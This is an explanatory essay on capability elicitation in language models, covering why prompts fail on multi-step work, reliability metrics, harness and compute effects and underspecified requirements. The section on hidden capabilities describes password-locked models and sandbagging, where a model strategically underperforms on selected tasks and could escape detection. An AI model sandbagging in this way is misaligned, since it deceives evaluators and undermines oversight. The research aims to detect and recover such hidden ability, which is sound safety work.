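# Why prompting often fails to get complex multi-step work from language models that can do it

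## What a model can do and what a prompt gets from it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People direct it with a prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including any instructions, examples, documents and earlier conversation. Prompting works well for short requests but fails more often on long tasks with many parts. A model may handle every part when given them one at a time, yet fail when given the whole task in a single prompt.

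Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has. Methods include writing a better prompt, giving the model tools or more computation, and training it a little more. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's result under one method and its result under the best known method. When a complex prompt fails, the person who wrote it wants to know whether the failure falls within this gap, so that a better method would fix it, or whether the model cannot do the work at all.

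A recurring example will be a company that gives a model 40 customer complaints. The model must read and sort them, apply a refund policy with eight rules, add up the refunds and write a one-page report that follows twelve rules about its form. No single part is hard, but applying the refund policy alone takes 320 checks, and one mistake can make the total wrong. If the report comes back well written but with a total that is $60 too high, the company cannot tell from that result alone whether the model is able to do the job.

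### How a model produces an answer

Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the model as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampling procedure picks one token. The software adds that token to the list, which is called the model's context, and runs the function again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

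Each token is picked partly by chance. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores, with a token of score z getting a probability proportional to e^(z/T). If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. Near zero, the top-scoring token is almost always picked. At higher temperatures a less likely token is sometimes picked, and since each token joins the context for the next, one different pick early on can change everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers ten runs of each of 500 tasks, measures the position of the first token at which two runs of the same task differ. In the complaints task, one run might file "arrived late and broken" under delivery and another under damage, and the two runs would then apply different refund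 rules.

An ambiguous prompt widens the range of answers a model may give. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) pointed out that the probabilities of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cover the ways any person might continue a text, so a vague prompt can draw contradictory continuations. They advised writing prompts that fit the wanted answer and rule out unwanted ones. For example, "Deal with these complaints" is too vague for a user who wants a refund report, because it fits 40 letters of apology equally well.

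The original GPT-3 went through only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers now add post-training, in which they train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning to reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and sets its default style, such as the length and layout of its answers.

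Many current models also work through a problem in text, called reasoning tokens, before they begin the answer. Because this text enters the context, later tokens can build on it. A model that writes out its eight checks for each complaint has 40 decisions in its context when it works out the total. Reasoning has brought large gains in mathematics, coding and science, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though models sometimes produce reasoning that is irrelevant or repeats itself without progress.

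A model usually runs inside a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A harness could let the model save each refund decision to a file and run a calculator over the file at the end. People often credit the model alone for results that depended partly on the harness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the two by calling GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system.

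### When a failure counts against the model

People who experimented with GPT-3 in 2020 repeatedly saw it fail at a task under one prompt and succeed under another. That experience still shapes how researchers test models. A success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure may reflect only a bad prompt, too few examples, or the wrong sampling settings. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) makes the same point about handwritten prompts for newer models.

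In an older form of the same idea, psychologists separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. A model without post-training can fail the same test because it does not answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers favour the right one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists "auxiliary task demands", things a test requires besides the ability in question, among the possible causes of such failures. The twelve rules of form are a demand of this kind. A model might apply the refund policy well in a plain list but less well when it also has to fit everything on one page.

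The asymmetry lets people blame any failure on the prompt, even when the model cannot do the task. No number of failed prompts can refute the claim that some prompt would work, because there are always others to try. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that safety tests therefore cannot set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, since testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of it.

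Failed prompts are some evidence that a model can't do a task. That evidence is stronger after a long automated search for a working prompt than after ten careless attempts, which is why Nordby wants to automate the search. Even then, failure can only raise confidence that the model lacks the ability, not prove it.

One success does not establish a capability, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes. For example, a model that approved every refund request would decide every valid claim correctly, even if it could not tell valid claims from invalid ones.

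### Capability as what happens when a model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin offer a definition meant to deal with both halves. They borrow from a philosophical tradition, dating from the early twentieth century, in which a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. They say a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". By "tried" they mean only that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task. They leave open whether this counts as trying in any richer sense.

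Changing the input can help show whether a model is doing a task. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same otherwise. For example, a model asked for 23 + 34 answers 57. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt begins with "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when the numbers change, so the model was not adding. A prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60 may also produce 57, but that answer is likely to change when only the wording does.

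The test also applies to the complaints. If one valid claim rises from $30 to $45, the total should go up by $15, provided the policy allows the full amount. Changing "add up the refunds" to "give the sum of the refunds" should leave the total the same. A model can pass both checks and still give a total that is $60 too high. In that case it attempted the task and made a mistake, which is a different finding from a total unrelated to the complaints.

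The definition also depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function, which maps tokens to scores. They treat the tokenizer, the temperature, the sampling procedure, the prompt and the harness as background conditions, like the lighting when an expert inspects vases. They admit this is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is to count as part of the model whatever stays the same in every evaluation, and they allow that a very elaborate harness may amount to a new model. The convention suits the study of prompting because it keeps the capability fixed while the prompt varies.

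The full definition is that a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. To apply this, an evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and measures the success rate among the rest. That rate is weak evidence if few outputs remain.

One objection is that "some set of background conditions" is too permissive, because almost any model could write the refund report if the prompt contained a finished copy. Harding and Sharadin reply that the model would then be copying. If someone changed a complaint but not the pasted report, the output would stay the same, so the answer does not count. This reply works when the prompt contains the whole report, but it helps less when the prompt gives away part of the work, for example by listing which complaints are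 valid and leaving only the arithmetic. The model is then trying to do a smaller task than the one in question, and the evaluator has to decide which task the test was about.

The behavioural test has other limits, some of which Harding and Sharadin point out. For tasks such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves almost no irrelevant changes to test with. The wording of a long answer, such as a one-page report, varies from run to run anyway, so a tester has to compare the decisions and totals inside it. The definition also still says "some set of background conditions", so a tester could search endlessly for conditions under which the model succeeds. Harding and Sharadin narrow the search in practice by asking about a particular deployment and holding fixed everything the user cannot change. A tester who asks whether this model can handle these complaints in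 this company's harness has far fewer prompts to try.

The analysis usefully distinguishes between a model not attempting the task its user had in mind and attempting it but failing. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in the prompt mostly make a model more likely to attempt the right task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Adding examples may therefore not fix bad arithmetic, since the model may already be attempting the right task.

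### Succeeding sometimes and succeeding every time

The definition requires reliable success, and much confusion comes from using weaker standards. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a formula that *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses for repeated tests. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time therefore has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, but practically no chance of succeeding in all 20. Even a model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20.

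Researchers write success in at least one of k attempts as pass@k and success in all k as pass^k, and published scores differ greatly depending on which measure is used. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives each agent three trials per task. It treats success in at least one trial as a sign of capability and success in all three as reliability, and scores fall by a factor of two to three from the first measure to the second. One success in three would not meet Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, but it would be a reason to look for conditions in which the model succeeds regularly.

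Tests on office work much like the complaints task show the same spread. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and internal support. The tasks include written company policies and a simulated customer or employee who gives some facts only when the model asks. Automatic checks look at the company's records at the end, so a message about a refund that never went through counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, had the highest average success rate, at 66.50% of attempts, and succeeded all 20 times on 47.53% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, averaged 51.70%. It succeeded at least once on 89.35% of tasks and all 20 times on 10.93%.

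If Claude Opus 5 had its average 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would get all 20 attempts right on about 0.03% of them. It actually did so on close to half, so it must be dependable on many tasks and weak on others. Qwen3.8-27B had both successes and failures on 78% of the tasks, under the same instructions. A single trial of any of those tasks would have made the model look either more reliable or less reliable than it was.

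Which measure matters depends on whether the answers can be checked. If a program can check them, as it can with much computer code, one success in 20 may be enough, since the user keeps the good answer and throws the rest away. The company with the complaints has no such check, because it needs the report to find the right total. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency separately, looking at whether repeated runs take similar steps and cost similar amounts as well as whether they succeed. Two runs that reach the same refund total through different steps may still be a problem for an auditor.

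### Evidence that the capability was there

When a prompt fails, four kinds of evidence commonly support the claim that the model could have done the task, but none of them proves it.

The most direct evidence that a model can do a task is another prompt that works. Holtzman and Tan argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that nearly every major capability credited to language models first came to light this way. In an unusually clean case, Reynolds and McDonell gave a version of GPT-3 French sentences to translate, using the format from OpenAI's paper with no solved examples. It scored 18.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs up to 100. When they changed the format to the word "French", a colon and the sentence, followed on the next line by "English" and a colon, the score rose to 33.3. Nothing in the new prompt could have taught the model any French. Adding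 one solved example to the new format lowered the score to 27.6. The model's outputs suggested that it had treated the example as part of a continuing story.

Most successful rewrites are harder to interpret. A longer prompt for the complaints task might say that a late delivery counts as a fault. If the first prompt left that out, the rewrite supplied a missing rule and did not reveal a hidden ability. Selection can also mislead, because someone who tries 50 prompts on the same 40 complaints and reports the best one has partly picked the luckiest.

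A model may also manage each step separately. It sorts the complaints correctly in one request, applies the policy in a second and adds a list of refunds in a third. These results show that it can do the steps, but they don't show whether it can combine them. To do that, it must choose the order, carry 40 decisions forward and cope with its own mistakes, which build up over steps. In the separate requests, a person did the planning and probably supplied clean input each time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* also warns against concluding from failed steps that a model can't do the whole task, because a system that narrowly fails every component task might still reach the required level by learning from material in its context.

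Longer reasoning or repeated attempts can turn failure into success, but eventual success doesn't by itself show that a model is capable. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, it would write a perfect refund report, yet nobody would call it capable. Real models assign some probability to almost any text, so saying that a model could produce a particular text tells us almost nothing. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget. Some behaviour is common under ordinary sampling, some is rare but appears with more attempts, and some lies behind a barrier, a run of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling seldom gets across. Success with a hundred times the computation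 shows what a model can do with that larger budget, and may not tell us much about what it will do with one prompt and one attempt.

The last kind of evidence is that light training works. Harding and Sharadin regard a model after training as a new model, but accept that if very little training produces a skill, the original probably had it. They propose the amount of computation needed as a rough gauge of how hard the skill was to elicit. Li and Liu show how training can produce a large change without adding anything new. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. The natural log of the odds between two behaviours then shifts by the difference in their rewards divided by β. Say a model writes out all its policy checks in 1% of answers and skips them in 99%. The odds against are 99 to 1, and the natural log of 99 is about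 4.6, so the two behaviours become equally common once the reward difference reaches 4.6 times β. On a benchmark this could look like a new skill, even though the model already had it and seldom used it.

A higher score alone doesn't show whether training taught a model something new or made it use an existing ability more often. Li and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-9B from 5.65% to 13.33% on their office tasks by training only a small set of added weights. Rare good runs may have become more common, or the model may have learned something new about the tools and policies. Its earlier successes in repeated attempts wouldn't settle the question, because a pass@k score neither predicts nor limits what training can achieve, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal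 definitions to distinguish teaching from elicitation. The two would be easy to confuse in the complaints task. Training on a few dozen old reports might bring out a skill at applying written rules, but it might equally teach the model that this company always rounds refunds down, which no prompt had mentioned.

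## How far results change while the model stays the same

Researchers can remove much of the doubt about whether training taught a model something or brought out what it already had. They do this by hiding a capability in a model themselves, so they know it is there and how good it is.

### Capabilities hidden on purpose

A password-locked model does good work only when its prompt contains a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training a capable model to give good answers to prompts with the password and to imitate a much weaker model's answers on prompts without it. For programming, they locked a model with about seven billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and took the poor answers from a model with about one billion. The locked model wrote code at roughly the weaker model's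 level unless the prompt contained the password.

The score with the password shows how much performance there is to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover it without the password by fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of a task. When answers were long, as in programming and mathematics, training on one good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a worked solution. When the examples came from a weaker model, results often stayed far below the level reached with the password, no matter how many examples there were. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password.

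Greenblatt and colleagues tested a method for tasks where nobody can write a good solution but a program can recognise one. They had the locked model answer 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated the process. This recovered most of the model's programming ability. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

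Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), again on models with hidden capabilities. Their prompting methods included solved examples and prefilled answers, where the tester writes the first words of the model's reply. According to the summary by Le, Tan and Williams-King in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning both recovered hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so for code. They add that activation steering, which adjusts the numbers inside a model by a fixed amount as it runs, failed.

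Le and colleagues found that steering had failed partly because adjustments have almost no effect until they move a model's internal state past a threshold. In one small model, the state measured −28 along one direction when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until they had moved the state about 61% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one, and then it jumped. Setting the state directly to its unlocked value recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance in eleven models. However, they learned the unlocked value by running the models with the password, so a tester who has never seen a model succeed would not have that value to use.

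### Locked and merely missed

Nobody has locked the model that gets the refund total wrong, and there are reasons to think its abilities could be either harder or easier to bring out than a locked model's.

An ordinary failure may depend on the context in more complicated ways than a password lock, which is a simple switch. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that they trained the good behaviour into the model just before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In a test with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. Skills that no one has specially trained may need even more data.

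Sandbagging, in which a model strategically performs below its ability, could be harder to detect if the model does it selectively. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* contrasts sandbagging with more widespread habits, such as an aversion to harmful tasks. Developers can remove a widespread habit because it shows up during general training. A model that sandbagged on only a few important tasks might never do so in training, though its odd weakness on those tasks could reveal the sandbagging.

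Skipped policy checks look more like a general tendency. A model that skips them on refunds probably skips them on insurance claims too, so examples from either task might help, and nothing in the model counteracts a better prompt. The password experiments show that a few examples can be enough to restore a skill when it is fully intact and a single switch controls whether the model uses it, but they don't show how often real failures are like that. Greenblatt and colleagues built artificial cases because they knew of only a few natural ones.

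### Changing a handful of weights

If a skill is already in a model, a very small change should be able to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tested how small the change can be by training only a randomly chosen set of weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it.

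If each weight is stored in 32 bits, 100 weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is about 400 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold a course in mathematics, so most of the skill must have come from the weights that did not change.

The result is weaker evidence about any particular task. A few hundred bytes could be enough to fix the answer format of a model that has had no post-training, but also to add a new rule, since "Always round refunds down" takes only 25 bytes.

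*Bits That Count* measures how much information a model takes in during training, regardless of its number of weights. The model predicts each training answer before learning from it. An answer to which it gave probability p counts as −log₂ p bits, so a coin-flip guess counts as one bit. The measure, called excess description length, is the total for all the training answers minus the finished model's total for the same answers.

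Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no refund decisions. A model that realises what the user wants after one example needs about one bit of information for the first decision and almost none afterwards. A model that guesses through 60 decisions before it works out the policy needs about 60 bits. In the experiments, bringing out existing knowledge took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach comparable performance, and sometimes a single example was enough. Needing so little information is good evidence that a model already had a broad skill such as arithmetic or reading. It can't distinguish a hidden skill from a new but very short rule, since both take few bits.

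### Giving the model more computation

Extra computation doesn't change a model's weights. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied its effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is a government body that tests advanced models. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, using the same simple harness for each model. They also included results from two earlier AISI cybersecurity tests, which covered a partly different set of models.

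In the main experiment, each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier turns. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the harness reported whether each answer was right or, in the medical test, gave a partial score. In the other half, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

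The table gives average gains across the six models, in percentage points except where noted. The gain from a larger budget is measured from the largest budget that testers usually allow. The gain from later answers is the difference between a model's first answer and its best result, so the two columns overlap and cannot be added.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from later answers |
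|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TerminalBench | Work in a computer terminal | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on its own scale) | 14.2 |

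The gains in software are small because the usual token budget is already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the same research but starts at one million tokens, and reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget reaches ten million. Testers' usual budgets are already enough to get most of that gain. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, but more tokens still made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

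Computation mattered most in long cybersecurity tasks. Models needed at least ten million tokens to solve around 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks. No model finished one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of the longest cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. This was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. In earlier cyber tests, AISI had found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many extra tokens as the last.

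Part of the benefit came from telling the model when an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, later answers added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. The scoring was also generous, since it counted a run's best answer even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then abandoned it. The company with the complaints would face the same problem if it paid for ten versions of its report, since it cannot check the totals.

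### Changing the harness

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures, which select what the model sees, carry out its actions and determine when to stop. Changing any of them can change the result, but studies have found effects of different sizes.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in February 2026 that two models could complete tasks of similar length whether they ran in METR's own general harnesses or in the coding products their developers sell. One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, is a plain loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. The other, Triframe, has the model propose several actions and rate them before it takes one.

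In METR's tests with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamplings of the results, so neither had a clear advantage. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. To check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, METR gave it four times as many, which barely changed the result. People using the commercial products usually check in on the work, but no one did in METR's tests, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its runs by offering further help as if a user were there.

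*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) reported a much larger effect. GAIA is a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a harness that gave it separate roles as planner, actor and reviewer.

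That 28-point difference leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other harnesses and no text editor, so the comparison changed the tools as well as the way of working. Starace had also turned off reasoning for every model. A harness that makes a model plan and review its work may help more when the model isn't already doing so in its reasoning tokens. GPT-5.5's score differed by only 6 points between its best and worst harnesses on the same questions.

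Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. With price and benchmark held constant, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did. But their usual baseline was one general-purpose harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code, and most of the alternatives were built for the benchmark being tested. Gundlach and colleagues warn that many of their results depend on that baseline and that the specialised harnesses may not work well elsewhere.

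By contrast, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found a larger gap between models than between harnesses. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, the gap between the best and worst model was 0.451 after allowing for the difficulty of each benchmark, and the gap between harnesses was 0.087. The two analyses measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues compared scores at equal prices, which hides part of the difference between models because better models tend to cost more. The Harbor analysis gives each harness a single average effect, so a harness that helps one model and harms another can appear to have no effect.

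The hardest version of the benchmark CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce a scientific paper's results from the paper's code. Claude Opus 4.5's score on it changed with the harness. HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 33.33% with the general-purpose harness and 42.22% with CORE-Agent, a harness made for the benchmark. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists 77.78% for the same model with Claude Code. It also lists 95.5% after people checked the grading by hand, but that increase came from fixing the test. The fair comparison is between 42% and 78%, each from a single run.

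Claude Opus 4.1 went in the opposite direction, scoring 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* discusses two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. The benchmark's developers don't know which is right. If it is the second, a company that upgrades its model might get better refund reports by deleting some of its old instructions.

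With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code did no better than a plain loop in METR's tests but far better than CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench. The tasks differed as well as the baselines, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a badly matched harness can lower a model's score a lot, while an elaborate one may add little to a simple one that works. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) is consistent with this. Across 36 AI research tasks, switching among three modern coding harnesses changed no model's best score in three attempts by more than 0.035. Average scores changed by up to 0.055, which means that the harness mostly affected consistency.

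However, no single harness suits every model. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks, compared choosing one harness for all the models with choosing a separate one for each. It used some of the tasks to make the choices and the rest to test them. In all 20 repetitions, choosing a harness for each model led to a larger number of fully correct results.

### Whether the help reveals ability or adds it

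All of these experiments face the objection that the help supplied ability or information the model lacked. A calculator gets the refund total right whether or not the model can add. Training can teach the model something it couldn't do before, and a model that makes hundreds of attempts while someone tells it which are wrong is getting information about the answer. If so, the higher score belongs to a more capable system, and the original prompt did not leave any of the model's ability unused.

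The objection is largely correct for tools. If the company gives the model a calculator and the total comes out right, the model has shown that it can decide the refunds and use a calculator, but not that it can add 40 numbers unaided. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this limit and say their password experiments test only abilities that some prompt could reach. They also rule out prompts that supply part of the skill, such as a translation prompt that contains a French–English dictionary.

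Small amounts of training seem to work mainly by making existing behaviour more common, which weakens the case against training. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on the weak model's poor answers, which could hardly teach them to do better, yet correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. They also tried reinforcement learning on a model that produced tokens from a fixed random distribution, and it learned nothing because there was no good behaviour to reward. It isn't safe to assume that training mainly brings out existing behaviour when the training is long or the examples contain facts the model could not have known.

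How much a model gains from extra computation depends heavily on feedback. When it works longer without tools and without being told whether it is right, any improvement has to come from the model itself. Telling it that an answer is wrong adds outside information, and the difference between 25.2 and 9.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam is a rough measure of how much that helps. The gain also varies by model. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving on FrontierMath at smaller budgets than most of their successors did, even though all six models had the same harness and the same limit.

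So the elicitation gap is still meaningful despite the objection, but its size depends on which kinds of help count. Someone who wants to know what is stored in a model's weights should exclude calculators and correctness feedback. For the company, a more practical test is whether it could provide the same help every month. It can easily provide a calculator, but not a checker who already knows the right total.

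### What a fair comparison holds constant

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) summarises a checklist that helps researchers avoid mistaking a lucky prompt or harness for a good one. Researchers should establish a baseline, decide what type of analysis to run and do a small pilot. They should also separate the data used for improvements from the final test data, and report what failed as well as what worked.

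*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more specific advice, based partly on AISI's protocol. It suggests using two to five test items for informal exploration and 70–80% for tuning, and keeping 20–30% unseen for a final evaluation.

For the company, one item would be a whole batch of past complaints with a total that someone has checked. With 20 batches, it might explore with 2, tune its prompt on 14 and keep 4 for a final test. Four is very few, since a prompt that gets the total right only 60% of the time would still pass all four about 13% of the time. The Network notes that the number of items usually matters more than the percentages used to split them, so the company would do better to find more old batches than to adjust the split.

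Everything in the comparison should be graded the same way. What else to keep the same depends on the question. To find out whether a new prompt is better, the company should keep the same model version, temperature, reasoning setting, tools and token budget. It should also keep the same provider, because providers may run the same model with a shorter context or less precise weights. To find out which of two models is more capable, it should tune the prompt for each, since a prompt that suits only one is a poor test of the other.

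Comparing harnesses is harder because each harness includes many of these settings. *MedicalHarness* keeps the tasks, model version, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds the same, but lets each harness use its own prompts, tool formats and stopping rules. This shows which harness works better as a whole, but finding out why requires changing one part of the harness at a time.

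METR (2024) calls failures caused by the test itself "spurious" and advises evaluators to fix them even during the final test, by correcting the score or running the task again. When it compared coding harnesses, for instance, METR found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so it scored them again. Evaluators may try to fix real failures on the tuning tasks, but must count any that remain in the final test.

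Comparisons between prompts should also account for token budgets, because a prompt that asks for every check in writing may do better only because it uses more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing results across a shared range of budgets instead of at a single point. If the company's new prompt does better only when it uses five times as many tokens as the old one, the company should test the old prompt with the larger budget before concluding that the wording made the difference.

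## Requirements that are left out or supplied late

A model with a good harness and plenty of computation can still fail because the prompt leaves out information the task requires. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this underspecification, which they define as leaving out essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible.

Requests for complex work nearly always leave out requirements, partly because people know things they don't think to write down. A clerk who has handled refunds for years discards duplicate complaints without thinking of it as a rule. People also notice many requirements only when an answer breaks them. According to Yang and colleagues, developers usually write a short prompt, look at some outputs and add an instruction for each fault they see, which reveals only the requirements that those outputs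 broke. In their example, a travel assistant should remind people about visas, but a developer who tests it only on domestic trips will never notice that the reminder is missing.

Suppose the company's prompt contains all eight refund rules and all twelve rules of form, but leaves three questions open. One customer complained about the same $60 kettle by email and through the website, and the prompt doesn't say how to handle duplicates. The policy allows refunds within 30 days, but the prompt doesn't say whether to count from purchase or delivery. Some letters give no price, and the prompt doesn't say whether to look it up, estimate it or list those claims separately.

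A model that counts both letters about the kettle can apply every rule it was given, add correctly and still produce a total that is $60 too high. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, it tried a slightly different task from the one the company intended, and succeeded at it. Counting this as a failure of arithmetic or judgement would underestimate the model.

### How a model fills the gaps

When a prompt leaves something open, the model uses defaults from its post-training, which suit typical requests. The refund report will therefore probably have clear headings, a polite tone and a summary at the top. These make the report look competent, but they aren't evidence that the model handled duplicates the way this company does.

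Yang and colleagues measured how often defaults match what people want in three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, GPT-4o collected possible requirements from published prompts, brainstorming about what could go wrong, and the mistakes of smaller models. Three people then marked the ones they thought important, and the researchers kept 20 per task that at least one person had chosen. A short program or a model judge checked each output against each requirement. On a sample that people also checked, the model judges agreed with them 95.6% of the time.

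Each prompt to Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini stated 10 of the 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement was stated in some prompts and left out of others. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which the models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of the combinations of model, prompt and unstated requirement, the model still met the requirement at least 98% of the time.

When the models had to guess requirements, they reached the 98% level in 70.7% of cases for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but in only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training already covers many format requirements because they are so widely shared, while conditional ones concern special cases that are hard to predict. The rule about duplicates is conditional, since it matters only when a batch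 contains duplicates.

Developers were also poor at choosing which requirements to write down. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts even when the prompt left them out. A prompt can therefore contain many instructions that make no difference and still lack the one that would.

Defaults are also less stable than instructions. The rate at which models met a requirement varied more than twice as much across prompts when the requirement was unstated. Yang and colleagues also compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Most updates had little effect or helped, but compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim, so a company relying on that default would have seen its reports change even with the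 same prompt.

Newer models may be better at guessing missing requirements, but sometimes they have nothing to base a guess on. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses. Each of its 48 computer tasks had one complete version and six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints (rules about which actions and data are allowed) were ambiguous or missing. A run succeeded only if it finished the task and obeyed all the original constraints, including any that the prompt had left out.

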